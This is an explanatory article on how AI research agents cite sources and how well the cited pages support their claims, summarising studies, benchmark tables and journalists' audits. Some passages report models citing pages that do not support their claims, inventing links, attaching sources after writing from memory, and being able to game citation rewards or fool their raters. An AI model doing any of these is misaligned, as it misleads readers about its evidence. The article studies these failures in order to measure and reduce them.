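One study measured how often missing context causes problems by having a model restore the context to each claim, then searching for evidence for both versions and comparing the outcomes. With Google as the search engine, Claimify did best, but about 19% of its claims still had a problem. In some cases, the verdict changed when the context was restored. In others, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one.

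Conditions are especially easy to lose when a claim is extracted from a sentence. "If the tower opens on time, the city will have 51,000 dwellings next year" does not mean that the city will have 51,000 dwellings next year. A checker should keep the original sentence next to each extracted claim and judge the citation against both.

Checking a claim also requires knowing where it came from. The statement about 312 empty flats is factual, but the number came from a spreadsheet, so a program that searches the web for it will find nothing and may mark it as unsupported. The agent should therefore record each claim's origin as it writes.

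### Knowledge that nobody has published

A rule that accepted only published sources would exclude new findings and a lot of old knowledge. Suppose the farmers in a valley all know that a certain road floods two days after heavy rain upstream. They learned this from their parents, and nobody has ever written it down. An agent planning deliveries could find an official map that shows the road as open all year. Under a strict rule, it could cite the map but not the farmers, so it would send a lorry down the road even when it was flooded.

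Relying only on publications would most disadvantage people who live in places with few newspapers, publishers or universities, or who belong to communities that pass on their history by word of mouth. An agent restricted in this way would know a great deal about London but very little about these places and communities, and it might give the impression that there was nothing more to know about them.

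One reply is that people with unpublished knowledge can publish it. A recorded interview with the farmers might count as published if a local library made it available to the public, and an agent could then cite it as a primary source for what the farmers said. But this puts most of the work on people who may have little time or money for it, and some communities have good reasons to keep what they know private. Publishing would also take too long to help the driver who is leaving this afternoon.

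A better reply is that an agent can pass on unpublished knowledge by changing what it asserts. If no published source supports the claim that a road floods after heavy rain, the agent can write "Two farmers told the dispatcher that the road floods after heavy rain", which the dispatcher's notes support. That is enough information for the driver to take another route. Readers can also judge the witnesses, who in this case live beside the road and have no obvious reason to lie.

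This is risky because anyone can tell an agent anything. A rival haulage firm could invent the flood, and a company could have its staff pose as satisfied customers. Attribution doesn't prevent such deception, but it stops the agent from presenting an anonymous message as established fact. How much the agent should rely on the message depends on what happens if it is wrong. A needless detour wastes some fuel, so the word of two farmers is enough. An unpublished report that a common drug is safe at twice the usual dose should not change anyone's treatment.

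Recording who supplied a piece of knowledge also helps credit the right people. For example, an AI company might announce that its model has discovered a new enzyme system, and a group of biologists might reply that they had studied it for years and shared their unpublished findings with the model.

This dispute involves several claims that need different evidence. Laboratory results could show that the enzyme system works as described, whoever found it first. Dated notebooks could show what the biologists knew and when, and records of their conversations could show what they told the model. Establishing that the model drew on their findings in its later work would also require tracing what information was available to it when it produced the result. Because the biologists had not published, a literature search could not reveal their contribution, so the absence of a published source describing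 the system would be weak evidence that the model found it independently.

OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier set of AI-generated proofs, that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. It said that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system had generated entirely would be misleading. By the same principle, an agent that builds on what a scientist or a farmer told it should name that person, if they agree, even when there is no publication to cite.

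## How can an agent be made to keep to its sources?

The simplest way to get sourced claims from an agent is to tell it to cite a source after every factual statement. A capable model will usually add the citations, but the sources may not exist or may not support the claims. Developers have therefore also changed when an agent looks for evidence, what it may write, how they train it, and what happens to a draft before the user sees it.

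### Citing during or after writing

The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation with citations added during writing. The software fetches passages, numbers them, and instructs the model to put the number of the supporting passage after each claim. For example, if asked about a bridge, the model might write "The bridge is 412 metres long [2]", where passage 2 comes from the official survey.

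Software can rule out invented references by rejecting any citation number that doesn't match a passage given to the model. But the model could still supply the name of a bridge's architect from its training and cite a survey that never mentions an architect.

Alternatively, an agent can write first and find support afterwards. A program splits the draft into claims and searches for evidence on each one. It then adds a citation, corrects the claim or deletes it. An early example is *RARR*, by Luyu Gao and colleagues (2022), which used language models and Google Search to research and revise a model's text. This method works on any text, including text from a model that can't search.

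A program that looks for sources after a claim is written can bias the search by starting from the claim. A search for "bridge 421 metres" will find a newspaper's misprint and miss the survey that gives the correct length, so the program should search for "how long is the bridge?" instead. Even a good match does not show what researchers call citation faithfulness, which means that the model relied on that source when it wrote the claim.

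Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for nearly every method. Their "correctness" score combines the share of a system's citations that were right with the share of the right citations that it found. "Coverage" is the share of the right citations that appear in the response. When both approaches used retrieval, the results were:

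| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, though only slightly on REASONS, while citing during writing was more correct on three of them. Among more elaborate methods, the trade-off was sharpest on FEVER. A model that reasoned step by step and cited as it wrote reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while a method that searched for and verified citations afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. The trade-off is only a tendency, however, because on ALCE the elaborate method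 that cited afterwards did better on both measures.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for high-stakes uses and during writing when precision matters most. They also conclude that retrieval improves citations more than anything else. When citations were added during writing, retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%. But on ALCE, adding citations after writing scored 88% without retrieval and only 34% with it, which contradicts their claim that retrieval helped on every dataset. Their definitions of coverage and correctness also overlap, and they do not explain why the two scores differ so much.

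Two library experts also rated samples of the answers. They judged that every claim was properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. However, 37% of the first group and 41% of the second had a citation that was fabricated or came from outside the dataset's sources. Larger models would probably do better, but at these error rates a developer should not rely on either approach for high-stakes work without a further check.

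### Choosing the evidence first

A stricter method is to select passages first and write only from them, as the title of a 2024 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, *Attribute First, then Generate*, suggests. For the housing memo, an agent could first select the census sentence with the population and the line in a housing register with the number of dwellings. The software would then hide everything else and have the model write each sentence from the passages chosen for it.

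The software then has a record of which passages it supplied for each sentence, so it can add the citation itself, and the reader has only a few lines to check. But the model can still add a detail from memory, or combine the two figures into the claim that the city is overcrowded. Selection can also leave out important information, such as a census footnote saying that the figure excludes students. If the agent selects only the main sentence, the model's summary will match that sentence but omit the exclusion.

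### Training models to support their answers

Developers can apply the methods above through instructions alone, but they can also train a model to find and use evidence. OpenAI made an early attempt with *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser that let it search, follow links, scroll and quote from pages. Software saved each quoted extract with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts.

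The researchers first collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, and trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers on accuracy, coherence, usefulness and support from trustworthy references. The researchers used the raters' overall preferences to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

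Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The references made rating feasible because raters could check claims against the extracts. But Nakano and colleagues warned that this training also rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

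*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to back its answer with an exact quotation. The researchers sent each question to Google Search, and the model wrote an answer followed by a passage from one of the results. Raters judged whether the answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers.

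The researchers started by prompting an existing model, Gopher, with a few examples. They trained it further on the answers that raters approved, and trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs. They then used the reward model both for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring outputs, and for picking the best of many candidate answers. They repeated this cycle several times, using each new model's answers for the next round of ratings.

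Raters found 80% of the best system's answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported. On 121 questions from ELI5, the figure was 67%. Much of the gain came from choosing among candidate answers. A model without reinforcement learning passed on 50% of the factual questions with its first answer, but on 80% when the reward model selected from 64.

However, supported answers were often false. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation made this error more likely, because there may be no web page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

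More recent work rewards citations more directly. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method that uses detailed rewards to select well-cited answers for further training. Another method, Front, trains a model to prefer a strong model's cited answers to a weaker model's. DR Tulu, a 2025 research agent, uses reinforcement learning with scoring criteria that change during training. It cites short snippets in its long answers, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

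Rewards like these are hard to design. If the reward is the share of citations that support their claims, a model can get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping. If it is the number of cited claims, the model can pad its answer with trivia. A sensible reward would therefore also depend on whether the model answered the question and whether it left claims uncited. A model may also learn to exploit the mistakes of whatever judges its citations, which WebGPT's developers feared would happen with human raters.

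Yu and colleagues argue that models treat footnote numbers as generic placeholders, and so sometimes write the wrong number or one that matches no source. Their method, C2-Cite, instead represents each citation marker by the average of the numerical representations of all the words in the document it cites. As the model writes, a classifier determines whether a citation should come next. If so, the model compares its current internal state with each document's average and cites the closest match.

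On the three datasets in ALCE, this improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over Front. It also means a marker can point only to a document the system has retrieved. But a document's average mostly captures its topic. The newspaper article and the official survey would probably have similar averages because both describe the same bridge, although only one gives its length as 412 metres.

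### Why an exact quotation can fall short

Ordinary software can check whether a quotation is exact by searching the source for it. GopherCite went further and, when its model was writing a quotation, restricted it to words that matched a retrieved document. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers who build on its models, returns references that identify the exact characters in the source document. With either system, readers can find the passage quickly and know that the model did not make it up, but they still have to decide whether it supports the claim.

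Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models support medical claims with quotations from their sources. They took four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and had a language model write 222 questions answerable from them. They gave 14 models the same relevant sections and asked for answers of two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. Software checked whether the quotations were verbatim, allowing for small formatting differences and omissions marked by an ellipsis. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the quotations alone supported every part of the claim.

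In a second run, the researchers changed one instruction. Instead of a short passage, they asked for one that supported every point in the claim. These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all the claims they made:

| Model | Exact quotation attached | Fully supported by exact quotations | Fully supported after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
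| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Most models could copy text accurately, but they often quoted too little to support the whole claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The passage it quoted recommended aspirin for that purpose but did not say when to start it. Details missing from the quotation accounted for most of the failures. Less often, a claim overstated the strength of a guideline's recommendation, applied the recommendation to a wider group of patients, or presented an association as a cause.

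Despite these failures, the sections Opus 5 had been given supported most of its medical advice. When the researchers searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The original request for a short passage also contributed to the failures. Under the new instruction, quotations were 27% longer on average, and support improved for nearly every model. GPT-4.1 mini did worse overall because it attached exact quotations to fewer of its claims.

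Long sentences were harder to support. Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its quoted claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. An agent could therefore improve its citations by putting fewer facts in each sentence. But length does not explain the whole gap between models, because GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length.

The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand, and each agreed with DeepSeek about 90% of the time. With a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, the share of quoted claims found to be fully supported fell from 38% to 30% for Opus 5 and from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4. The test was also relatively easy, because the researchers had designed the questions to be answerable from the guidelines.

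An exact quotation can also mislead by leaving out its context. If a report says "critics claimed that the bridge was unsafe, but inspectors found no fault", an agent could quote only "the bridge was unsafe", and a program would confirm that the report contains those words. For some claims, no short quotation would be enough. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Unless a source says so outright, supporting this would require evidence about every president's career.

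### Checking a draft and dropping claims

Finally, a separate checker can compare each claim in a draft with its cited passages before the user sees the draft. The checker should see the passages but not the writer's explanation of why they are relevant, since a persuasive explanation could hide a gap in the evidence. It can remove an unsupported claim, flag it for the user, or send it back to the writer.

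Sending a claim that lacks full support back for revision is often better than deleting it. In the clinical study, a checker that deleted every such claim would have removed 414 of Opus 5's 658 claims, although the guideline sections contained the missing evidence for 316 of them. A checker should therefore look for a better passage first, then try narrowing the claim to what the passage states, and delete the claim only if both fail.

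A checker also makes mistakes, and a developer has to decide how high to set its confidence threshold for keeping a claim. Suppose an agent drafts 100 claims, of which its sources support 80. The checker keeps 70, of which the sources support 66. Precision, the share of claims in the report that the sources support, rises from 80% to 94%. The checker removes 16 of the 20 unsupported claims, but also 14 supported ones.

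Whether the checker is worth using depends on how much harm an unsupported claim does. If each supported claim adds 1 point and each unsupported claim subtracts c points, the original draft scores 80 − 20c and the checked version scores 66 − 4c. The checked version scores higher if c is greater than 14/16, or about 0.9, so the checker is worth using if an unsupported claim does about as much harm as a supported claim does good.

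A stricter threshold might leave 50 claims, of which the sources support 49. Precision would rise to 98%, but the checker would have removed another 17 supported claims and only 3 more unsupported ones. That is worthwhile only if an unsupported claim does nearly six times as much harm as a supported claim does good. Precision alone makes the strictest checker look best, so a developer should also look at how many supported and unsupported claims each increase in the threshold removes.

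GopherCite's developers faced the same choice with whole answers. They set a minimum score from the reward model, below which the system replied "I don't know". When it answered only about 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to about 90% on the factual questions, and from 67% to about 80% on those from ELI5. For every 100 factual questions, it withheld about 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. Abstaining worked better on ELI5, where the system made more mistakes. For every 100 of those questions, it withheld about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones.

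A strict checker makes sense for drug doses or a court filing, where one unsupported statement can do serious damage and the reader can look elsewhere for anything missing. It makes less sense for a researcher gathering leads, who will check them anyway and would rather see a doubtful claim with a warning than not see it.

Points also give all claims equal weight, though claims are seldom equally important. If one of the 14 lost claims was a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, the checked report could do more harm than the draft, and its reader couldn't tell that anything was missing. The agent should flag possible safety warnings instead of deleting them, and keep a list of everything the checker removed. In the example, a pharmacist could restore all 14 supported claims by reviewing the 30 on that list.

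## How often do the cited sources support what agents say?

In audits published since 2023, the share of AI systems' citations that supported the sentences they followed ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters. Some of this variation reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers chose to count.

### What the percentages measure

Much of this work builds on a test called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A rater first decides whether a statement makes sense in its context. If it does, the rater puts "according to [source]" in front of it and asks whether an ordinary reader of that source would agree. "According to the regional newspaper, the bridge is 421 metres long" passes if the newspaper printed that figure,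 even if it swapped two digits by mistake. The same claim attributed to the tourist board fails if the board's page never mentions the length. This test is narrower than Wikipedia's because raters check only the named source.

To score a whole answer, researchers usually calculate two numbers:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all checkable statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

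Suppose a report contains 10 checkable statements and 12 citations. The cited pages fully support 7 of the statements, so recall is 70%. Nine of the 12 citations support the statement they follow, so precision is 75%.

An uncited statement lowers only recall, while an irrelevant extra footnote on a well-supported sentence lowers only precision. An agent can also raise either number without finding new evidence. Deleting the 3 bad citations would bring precision to 100% but leave 3 statements unsupported. The agent could bring recall to 100% by deleting those statements, but the reader would learn less.

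Liu, Zhang and Liang used both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which human raters checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that the raters found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. These figures are now mainly useful as a historical baseline, because AI products have changed a great deal since 2023.

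### Deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web many times and then writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents in May 2026, using 130 questions from two existing test sets. Their software extracted each citation and the sentences it seemed to cover, fetched the cited page and applied three tests. "Link Works" checks whether the page opens. For "Relevant Content", a language model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the claim. For "Fact Check", a language model judges whether the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

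| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
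| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Citations from all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models almost always lead to a working page, usually on the right topic. Readers can therefore easily miss that a page doesn't support the claim, because they have to find the relevant passage to notice. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

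Despite its name, Fact Check measures whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about, so GPT-5.4's score of 48% does not mean that the cited pages contradicted the other 52% of its claims.

The software's way of matching citations to sentences probably lowers the scores too. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An agent might write two sentences of background from memory and then cite a page for the third. If the page supports only the third sentence, the agent gets one pass and two failures. However, a reader might also think the citation covers all three sentences, and a careful writer would have made clear which ones it covers.

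The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for 16.7% of questions, and another model did so for 83.3%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of reports out of 130, but they match 5 and 25 out of 30. If each model was tested on only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's support score is based on just five reports.

Onweller and colleagues work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that advises businesses on using AI and did not develop any of these models. Their ranking of the models deserves less weight than the gap between relevance and support, which they found in every model they tested.

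### The effect of searching more

It seems natural to let an agent search more if its citations are poor. Onweller and colleagues tried this with two models, varying the maximum number of tool calls (such as web searches) from 2 to 150. These are the shares of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
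| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 42%, averages a fall of 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. It describes neither model well. GPT-5.4 lost nearly four-fifths of its starting score, and Opus 4.6 lost just over a quarter.

Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every search depth, so the agents were still finding suitable sources. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to synthesise and mixed up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but more searching can also change what an agent tries to say. An agent that reads a hundred pages instead of two may go beyond a few obvious claims and include many specific figures, each of which it could get wrong.

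A longer search could produce a more useful report even if it lowers the share of claims that the cited sources support. Suppose a short search yields 10 cited claims, 8 of them supported, and a long one yields 60, 24 of them supported. The share falls from 80% to 40%, but the reader gets three times as many supported claims. The reader also gets 36 unsupported claims instead of 2, so the longer report is better only for someone who is prepared to check it.

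The exact shape of the decline is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, higher than in any run here with a limit of 10 or more. Onweller and colleagues report that the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in that test. Before tightly limiting searches, a developer should repeat the experiment with their own agent and count supported and unsupported claims separately.

### Claims that the agent did not cite

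Checking citations reveals little about claims that have none. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore started from the claims. They collected over 170,000 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people, including records of what each system searched for and found. They also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts to four models released between February and May 2026.

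The researchers split answers that involved a web search into single claims. They then used a language model to look for support for each claim, first in the citation directly after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the search had returned but the agent had not cited.

The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the system. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14–53% of claims. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any search result and probably came from what the models learned in training.

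Amani and colleagues also had a language model with web access rate the factuality of claims from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for the donated conversations:

| Where the claim had support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation directly after it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| An uncited search result | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
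| Nowhere in the search results | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

The columns are not comparable because users asked each system different questions. Within every column, claims without support scored lowest, which suggests that a sourcing rule would remove claims less accurate than average. Claims with uncited support scored almost as well as those with cited support, so having evidence seems to matter more for accuracy than citing it. However, readers can only check the evidence that the agent cites.

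The comparison is somewhat biased against the unsupported claims. If a true fact is hard to find online, the agent's search results might not support it, and the model rating its factuality might also fail to find evidence for it.

Searching did not always make answers more factual. Amani and colleagues turned search off for the prompts on which each model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3 had searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts, and the average factuality of its answers to them fell from 3.50 to 2.81 without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had searched for 825, and its score on those prompts rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

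The researchers worry that agents use web pages without crediting them. A large share of claims are supported by pages the agents didn't cite, which is consistent with this worry, but the model may have already learned those claims in training.

### References that lead nowhere

Some citations can't be checked against a claim because the cited page does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that 10 models and agents gave in answers to 100 research questions. If a link failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and called it "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it did not.

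Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed, and 3–13% were classed as hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest share of hallucinated links, at 13.3%, and gave 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% were hallucinated. Most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it found them by searching instead of making them up.

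Failure rates also vary by subject. In a second test with over 168,000 links, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on healthcare questions, compared with 4.0% on mathematics questions.

Amani and colleagues found a hallucination rate of only 1–2%, but this is not clear evidence of progress. They counted a link as hallucinated only if the website reported that the page did not exist and the archive had no copy. Rao and colleagues also counted other server errors and failed connections, which can happen with real pages.

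Both groups describe their figures as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push them up, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it looks the same as an invented one. Amani and colleagues classed 3,190 of ChatGPT's links as hallucinated even though they had appeared in its search results. A search engine seldom returns pages that never existed, so many of these pages probably existed.

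Broken links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

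Most unsupported claims would remain unsupported even if every link worked. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 99% of GPT-5 Mini's links worked, but the pages supported only 39% of its claims.

### Tests by journalists

News organisations have run their own audits, partly because AI systems attach their names to these answers. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took 10 articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of a Google search.

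The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). They rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools also invented links or cited copies of an article on other websites.

This test measures whether a system can trace a quotation to its source, not whether its citations support its claims. An agent that writes a summary usually has the article already and does not have to identify it from an excerpt, so the result is more relevant to users who ask where a quotation came from.

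The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Each organisation asked all four assistants the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added local questions. The journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers in total, according to a companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In 45% of the answers, they found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user.

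AI assistants' answers about news were weakest on sourcing, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. In the study, 31% of answers had serious problems with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

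The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes examples of answers that distorted a cited page. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity searched a Georgian broadcaster's coverage for reports that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, found none, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not made one, although the lack of coverage did not support a claim either way.

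The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study but warns that the results are not directly comparable. According to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, the Polish research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a replication in January 2026 with results similar to those from other countries.

A smaller test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, had worse results. Every day in September 2025, he asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five most important news stories, with the specific link to at least one article for each. Of the 839 links they gave, only 311 led to a news article, according to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*. Another 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. The chatbot's description matched the linked article for only 142 links, or 17% of the total. Roy was the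 only judge and used a single prompt. Same-day local news is also a hard case, though many people would reasonably expect a search tool to handle it.

### A correct citation can still be unfaithful

A citation can have a working link, be relevant and support its claim, yet still give the wrong impression of how the agent reached that claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes citation correctness, which requires only that the document supports the claim, from citation faithfulness, which requires that the model relied on the document to produce it. In what the paper calls post-rationalisation, a model generates a claim from prior knowledge and then attaches a document that happens to agree. Up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment were unfaithful.

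An agent might remember from its training that a bridge opened in 1987, then find a web page with the same date and cite it. To test whether the agent relied on the page, a researcher can give it a copy with the date changed to 1989 and ask again. An agent that relies on the page should now answer 1989, or at least mention the conflict. If it still answers 1987 and cites the altered page, it did not base its answer on the page. The agent may have had good reasons to stick with 1987, but it had no good reason to cite a page that gives a different date.

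Faithfulness, meaning whether the agent actually drew on the source it cites, hardly matters for a single claim that someone has checked. A reader who opens the original page sees 1987 whether or not the agent got the year from it, and Wikipedia does not require editors to say where they first learned a fact.

Whether an agent writes from its sources or from memory matters more for claims that nobody has checked. Ten correct citations are good evidence that the eleventh is correct if the agent writes from its sources, but if it writes from memory, they show only that it remembered ten facts correctly. The eleventh claim might be about an obscure bridge that the agent misremembers, and the agent might cite whichever page looks closest.

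Looking for sources afterwards also makes it easy to cherry-pick. Suppose 20 similar studies have tested a food supplement and two of them found a benefit. An agent that starts from the claim that some studies found a benefit can cite those two and score 100% for both precision and recall. An agent that read all 20 first would probably tell the reader that most found nothing. Precision and recall don't reflect this difference because they don't take into account the sources the agent left out.

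### Errors by the judges

Onweller and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a page supports a claim, as did Amani and colleagues. This cost far less than paying people to read thousands of pages would have, but such judges make mistakes. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier test of automatic judges, AttributionBench, on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80%. They reviewed 50 to 100 of their own judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but do not report how often they agreed with it.

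The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of claims with support, t the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and f the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The audit will then report:

tp + f(1 − p)

If the cited sources support 70% of an agent's claims, a lenient judge that accepts 95% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones will report 71%. A strict judge that accepts 85% and 5% will report 61%. Two audits of the same agent could therefore differ by ten points because they used different judges. The lenient judge's figure is closer to the true share only because its errors nearly cancel out, and it still misjudges 8% of the claims.

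Researchers can correct for this if they estimate t and f from claims that people have labelled:

p = (reported share − f) / (t − f)

For both judges in the example, this correction gives the true figure of 70%. It needs a good number of unsupported claims in the labelled sample, because those are the only claims the judge can wrongly accept.

Amani and colleagues checked their judge of support on 30 examples, and it matched the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time, and their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.17. If they used two labels, the more common one would have made up about 85% of their labels. A judge that always gave that label might have done nearly as well. Few examples had the other label, so the check provides little evidence about the judge's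 errors on them.

The factuality scores are weaker still. For whole answers, the judge came within one point of the annotators' median on the five-point scale in only 67% of cases, and kappa among the annotators was close to zero. The human checks that Amani and colleagues list do not cover the factuality of individual claims.

Better models will not remove all of this disagreement, because some cases are borderline. One answer in the EBU study said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the cited article suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster's evaluator counted this as a failure, but another careful reader might have accepted it.

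### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These audits would not be comparable even with a perfect judge, because they score citations differently. Suppose an agent writes "The town has 5,000 residents and two schools" and cites one source for the population and another for the schools. Liu, Zhang and Liang would count the sentence as fully supported and both citations as good, because the two sources together support the whole sentence. Onweller and colleagues compare each cited page with the whole sentence, so both citations would probably fail.

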